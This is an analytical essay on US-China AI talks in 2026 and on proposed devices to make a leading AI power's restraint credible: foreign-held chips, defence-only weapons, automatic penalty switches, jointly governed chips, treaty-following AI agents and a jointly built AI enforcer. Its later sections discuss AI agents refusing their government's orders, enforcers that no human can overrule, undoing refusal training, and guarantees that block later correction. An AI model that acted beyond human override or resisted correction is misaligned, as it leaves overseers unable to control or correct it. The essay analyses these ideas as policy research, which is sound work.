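By early December 2026, the United States and China had not announced negotiations on any of the three proposals. They had started to discuss narrower risks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then held the first session of an AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the governments agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

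The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their agenda is narrower than the name suggests. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

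The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Without such rules, a government could keep an embarrassing accident to itself without breaking any promise.

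Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). Trump also said they both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report).

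None of this transfers control of AI. Each country still owns its models and chips, commands its own forces and decides for itself what counts as a major military action. Neither has promised to give up or share anything if it pulls ahead. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect competition between them. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

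Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most cooperation the US-China relationship could support. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In Forethought's example, uncertainty about who will win makes a power-sharing agreement most valuable to both countries. McGuire argued that it also makes cooperation harder, because each government still hopes to win.

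## Devices proposed to hold a state that has pulled ahead in AI

If the United States or China won a race for advanced AI, the loser would depend on the winner's restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what the United States could set up beforehand to convince rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. They argue that reassuring rivals would serve American interests, because a frightened rival might otherwise start a preventive war while it still could.

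Restraint in this sense is a smaller promise than the equal split of resources in Forethought's example, because the United States would keep its AI and the wealth from it, and give up only the option of crushing other states. A device that could not secure this promise could hardly secure an equal split.

### Why a costly gesture proves little

Patell and Guest describe two problems. In the power shift problem, a state's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do with an overwhelming advantage, and a penalty that looks large today might then be trivial. In the type shift problem, the state's intentions change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

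Even a small chance of such a change can lead the rival to fight. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units from a preventive war and 200 from being dominated. In the model, it fights if it thinks the chance of domination is above 5 per cent (10/200).

The leading state might try to prove its good faith by making a large sacrifice now. The paper's appendix shows why this fails if the sacrifice is the same whatever the state does later. Let m be the size of the sacrifice and c the leading state's loss from war. An aggressive state would gain V by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained state would gain nothing. The rival attacks unless it sees the sacrifice.

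- A restrained state gets −m if it pays and −c if it does not, so it pays when m is below c.
- An aggressive state gets V − m if it pays and later exploits its advantage, and −c if it does not pay, so it pays when m is below V + c.

If c is 10 and V is 100, the restrained state will pay up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 110, so any price high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. The payment, m, also does not affect later conduct, because the state has lost it whether or not it exploits its advantage. Spreading the cost over many years does not help if the payments continue regardless of what the state does.

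The result changes if the state loses m only when it breaks its promise. An aggressive state then gains V − m from exploiting its advantage, so it holds back if m is at least as large as V. This is the keeping condition for a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation and so has only the collateral to lose.

Damage to a state's reputation is a penalty of this kind, but it is probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no means left to do so. Patell and Guest also consider giving Congress more say over the use of force, but any such law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill that never became law defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and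 end within hours.

Stronger devices would either increase the penalty for a breach or make a breach impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls the first kind "soft" and the second "hard". The table compares the main proposals.

| Device | Does its hold grow with the leader's power? | Can a rival check it? | Could the leader seize or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips held abroad | Only if the leader keeps sending more | Easily abroad, with difficulty at home | Yes, by force or by building more at home |
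| Weapons that fire only in defence | No, unless new weapons have the same limits | Only with access to secret weapons | Yes, by building weapons without limits |
| Automatic loss of assets | Yes, if it covers new assets | Only with access to sensitive sites | Yes, by building outside the system |
| Chips with jointly controlled rules | Yes, while AI depends on those chips | Partly, through joint design and testing | Slowly by making other chips, or suddenly through a secret flaw |
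| Treaty-following AI | Yes, while the state relies on it | Not reliably with present methods | Yes, by retraining it or using other systems |
| Jointly built enforcer | Only if it grows as fast as the leader | In principle, but nobody has tried | Yes, by capturing or outgrowing it |

### Chips in another country's hands

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Money is poor collateral for a state that is pulling ahead. If the third party must return it on a fixed date, the state can wait for that date and then attack. The state might also care little about losing the money if AI had made its economy many times larger.

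Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would keep many of them in a country it had little control over. It would train and run its models on them remotely, so it could leave them there indefinitely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

A state whose strength comes from AI should value computing power more as AI improves, so chips may hold their value as collateral better than money does. But the number of chips abroad has to grow with the total. If the United States starts with a third of its chips abroad, then doubles its total every year by building only at home, the share abroad falls to a twelfth in two years. A duty to keep the share constant would reduce this problem, and a breach would give rivals an early warning. Rivals could count the chips in the host country, but to know the share they would also have to count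 those in the United States, including any in secret data centres.

Choosing a host is difficult because it must be independent enough to act against the United States, yet the United States must trust it not to copy its models or seize the chips on a pretext. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. But most of those countries are American allies, and China might doubt that any of them would destroy American property on China's behalf.

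The United States might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder, but perhaps not much harder for a state with an overwhelming lead. The host would also have to carry out its threat knowing that it might be the next target. If the United States had copies of its models at home, it could keep running them on its remaining chips.

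### Weapons that fire only in defence

Another approach is to limit what the leader's weapons can do. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. Such a weapon would use sensors and software to detect whether an enemy had attacked, and would fire only if one had. In a simpler version, a missile would disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. Governments already put coded locks on nuclear weapons, but those locks stop individuals from firing them without authority and do not restrain the military as a whole.

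According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to know that the weapons had these limits, that nobody had removed them, and that the United States was not building other weapons without them. The limited weapons would also have to make up most of the arsenal. A state could meet all these conditions and later become able to win without the limited weapons, for instance through cyberattacks.

Both sides would also have reason to deceive the software. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favour a test that it secretly knew how to fool. Limits on location are easier to agree on, because the software only has to determine where the weapon is.

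Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine drones whose AI would refuse to take part in offensive action, and call this one of their most speculative ideas. Offensive action is hard to define, since a government may regard a strike on an enemy's missile launchers as defence. But Patell and Guest think even an imperfect limit could help, because a rival has less reason to start a preventive war if American weapons would probably succeed in defence and probably fail in a first strike.

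### Penalties that trigger themselves

Patell and Guest use the term "automatic degradation" for a device that would lock or destroy assets the United States needs on evidence of an American first strike. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. No foreign host would have to dare to act, and the penalty could grow if the switch also covered whatever the United States built later.

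To trust the switch, a rival would have to inspect some of the most secret sites in the United States. The United States would fear that the rival might shut down its data centres by forging evidence of a first strike. The larger the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that nobody could forge such evidence.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted sanctions. If Iran later broke the limits, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions in the Security Council. To prevent this, Resolution 2231 allowed any participant in the agreement to notify the Council of significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto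 that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to keep the relief in place.

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The Security Council did not vote to continue the sanctions relief, so the sanctions came back into force in September, as the resolution provided. Russia and China refused to recognise this, arguing that the three European governments had no valid right to start the process. The mechanism had worked as designed, but sanctions are effective only if governments apply them, and Iran could still turn to two major powers that denied the sanctions were in force.

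A switch at a data centre would apply the penalty without relying on other governments. But the Iranian case shows that when a penalty is automatic, the dispute can shift to whether the complaint that triggered it was valid. A dominant state could similarly claim that a complaint against it was invalid to justify disconnecting the switch. Iran was also much weaker than the countries punishing it, so its case is poor evidence that such a rule could restrain the world's strongest state.

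The Security Council could have stopped the countdown by passing a resolution. Patell and Guest are unsure whether a device aimed at the United States should have a similar override. A dominant state might find a way to use the override to cancel its own punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous without one.

### Chips whose rules need several signatures

Limits on AI chips would restrict the source of the leader's strength before any first strike. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a second processor alongside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could report what the chip was doing or stop it from working. Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement under which all such chips would enforce the same rules. The rules might, for example, prevent a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

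The chips would accept new rules only if all the participating governments, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed the change. If a new American president repudiated the agreement, the chips would therefore remain bound by the existing rules. This makes the device unusually well suited to binding governments whose intentions may change.

Governments could also give each other a veto over their computing. Each bloc's chips would need an operating licence that the other bloc could withhold. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this veto regularly. Its purpose would be to help a lagging state persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

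The two sides would first have to trust the hardware. Each could supply its own version of the second processor, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Testing at that rate might deter a government from equipping a large secret data centre with tampered devices, but it would offer little protection against the theft of a powerful model, which may require only one.

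A government could escape openly by making ordinary chips again. No country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely by itself, so others would have time to react. If advanced AI helped the leader build the missing factories, others would have less time.

A secret escape would be worse. If the United States found a flaw that let it free its own chips, and then refused to sign any rule change that would free China's, China would still have to obey rules that no longer bound the United States. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the possibility of this could make the arrangement unacceptable to important states.

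They conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported what they were doing and did not enforce any rules. Either government could then break the agreement more easily, but the other could respond at once. Strong enforcement is dangerous when it also restrains the victim of a breach. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because the other side would respond too late, but they do not find this particularly plausible at present.

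They also offer a simple model of when such agreements would hold. If each side values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and the first to break the agreement has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, then a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in. That chance of winning fits two fairly equal rivals. In a cruder version, in which losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the risk needed is about 11 per cent, rising to about 30 per cent if the first to break the agreement has a 95 per cent chance of winning. An agreement that is stable between equals may therefore fail once one of them is clearly ahead.

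Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer promising only that it will not threaten others' security, because it could then keep developing AI. They think the laggard should prefer a limit on the lead itself, because someone might later invent a threatening technology that the narrower promise did not cover, when the laggard was too weak to demand a new one. This gives a lagging state a strong reason to bargain early.

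The hardware is not ready for such bargaining, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that even partial versions could give governments valuable options.

### AI that obeys a treaty

A government could also build its promise into the AI systems that carry out its orders. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that would obey their government except when an order would break a designated treaty. An agent here is an AI system that can pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions.

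Suppose the United States has promised by treaty to give other countries a tenth of its computing power, and an official orders an agent to reassign that tenth to the armed forces. The agent would first look for relevant clauses in the treaty, consider how they might apply and estimate the chance that the order would break it. If the wording was unclear, the agent could consult the rulings of a designated arbitration body. It would refuse the order if that chance was above an agreed level.

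Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaty-following agents could make a leader's promise to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. They also point out that human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. Agents loyal only to their government would do neither, so replacing officials with such agents would remove a check that exists today.

The more work a government gave to AI agents that followed the treaty, the harder it would be to act without them. But the government might give a forbidden task to agents in a department the treaty did not cover. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also easily undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A rival would have to confirm that an agent had obeyed the treaty when inspectors tested it, and that nobody had altered it since.

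Current AI systems may also be unreliable at deciding legal questions. In an experiment at the 2025 Jessup moot court, an international law competition for students, AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but did not follow it when answering.

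This second weakness is serious for an agent that acts as its own certifier. If its written reasoning does not reflect how it decided, a rival cannot use that reasoning to check whether the agent follows the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss many of these problems and say their proposal depends on further research.

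### An enforcer that both sides build

Forethought suggests using AI to impose penalties as well as to refuse orders. Each country could install AI-controlled systems able to badly damage that same country if it broke the agreement. It could also let AI systems retaliate against a breach by the other side, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Each country would then have to verify that the other's systems would impose the penalty, which might be as hard as checking for a breach.

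The United States and China could instead jointly build a single impartial military force, strong enough to deter either country from breaking the agreement and controlled by AI systems bound to the agreement's terms. In the past, a force this powerful would have been the most valuable target for either side to capture. Forethought thinks AI could reduce that danger, because the two countries would design the controlling systems together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

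That is a lot to expect of AI systems, since Patell and Guest note that nobody yet knows how to make them reliably refuse certain requests. The enforcer would also have to grow as fast as the stronger country. If both countries had to give the enforcer a fixed share of their resources, it could treat a missed contribution as a breach while it was still strong enough to respond. But the leader might make better use of the resources it kept, or discover a weapon the enforcer could not counter.

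If the enforcer did stay strong enough, both governments would have given up control to a machine that neither could overrule. This is hard to avoid, because a commitment offers little security against officials who can cancel it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that commitments made by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a further reason to delegate decisions to the agents.

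### Successor systems and permanent promises

AI systems already help to develop other AI systems, so a government may use a system bound by the agreement to build a successor that is not. Patell and Guest suggest allowing each system to help with AI development only if the next system carries the same guarantee. A penalty could also apply automatically if inspectors detected the United States building systems outside the agreement. But developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of a single system, and the guarantee would have to survive many generations of them.

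The rule would also have to cover inventions, because a model that refused to plan an attack might still contribute to research that produced a decisive weapon. Forbidding all such research would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, since discoveries often have both peaceful and military uses.

A guarantee that worked would create risks of its own. Safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee that passed unchanged from one generation to the next would deliberately suppress that ability. Someone could also use the same method to make a bad principle permanent. Patell and Guest add that once the United States could bind itself, adversaries might try to coerce it into commitments that went well beyond respect for their survival.

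Limits on scope could reduce the harm. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow some basic uses, such as small-scale computing, whatever rules governments later adopted. A time limit might also help. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may need protection only until they catch up or the two sides settle on a new order. For example, the holder of American collateral could return it several years after the United States reached a specified level of AI capability. This would suit a temporary lead, but if the lead kept growing, a rival would be at least as vulnerable when the guarantee expired as when it began.

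### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be very difficult if rivals were confident that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it against them, though great political effort and technical breakthroughs might still make it possible. They are more hopeful if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them.

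A device can do less and still prevent war if a rival doubts that the United States will gain such an advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then attack. The overall risk is 6 per cent, just above the 5 per cent threshold for preventive war in the earlier example. A device that lowered the chance of attack from 40 to 30 per cent would reduce the overall risk to 4.5 per cent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the device would have to lower the chance of attack from 40 to 5 per cent.

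Combining several imperfect devices could therefore be worthwhile, although Patell and Guest do not claim restraint is the best strategy. They say governments should also consider keeping AI capabilities balanced or not building superintelligence at all. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more speculative devices today, and are not sure it should.

A device that lowers a rival's fear from 6 to 4.5 per cent may prevent a war while the outcome is uncertain, but it may not bind the United States if that country later gains the advantage. The United States may still be able to seize the chips, retrain the agents or disconnect the switch.
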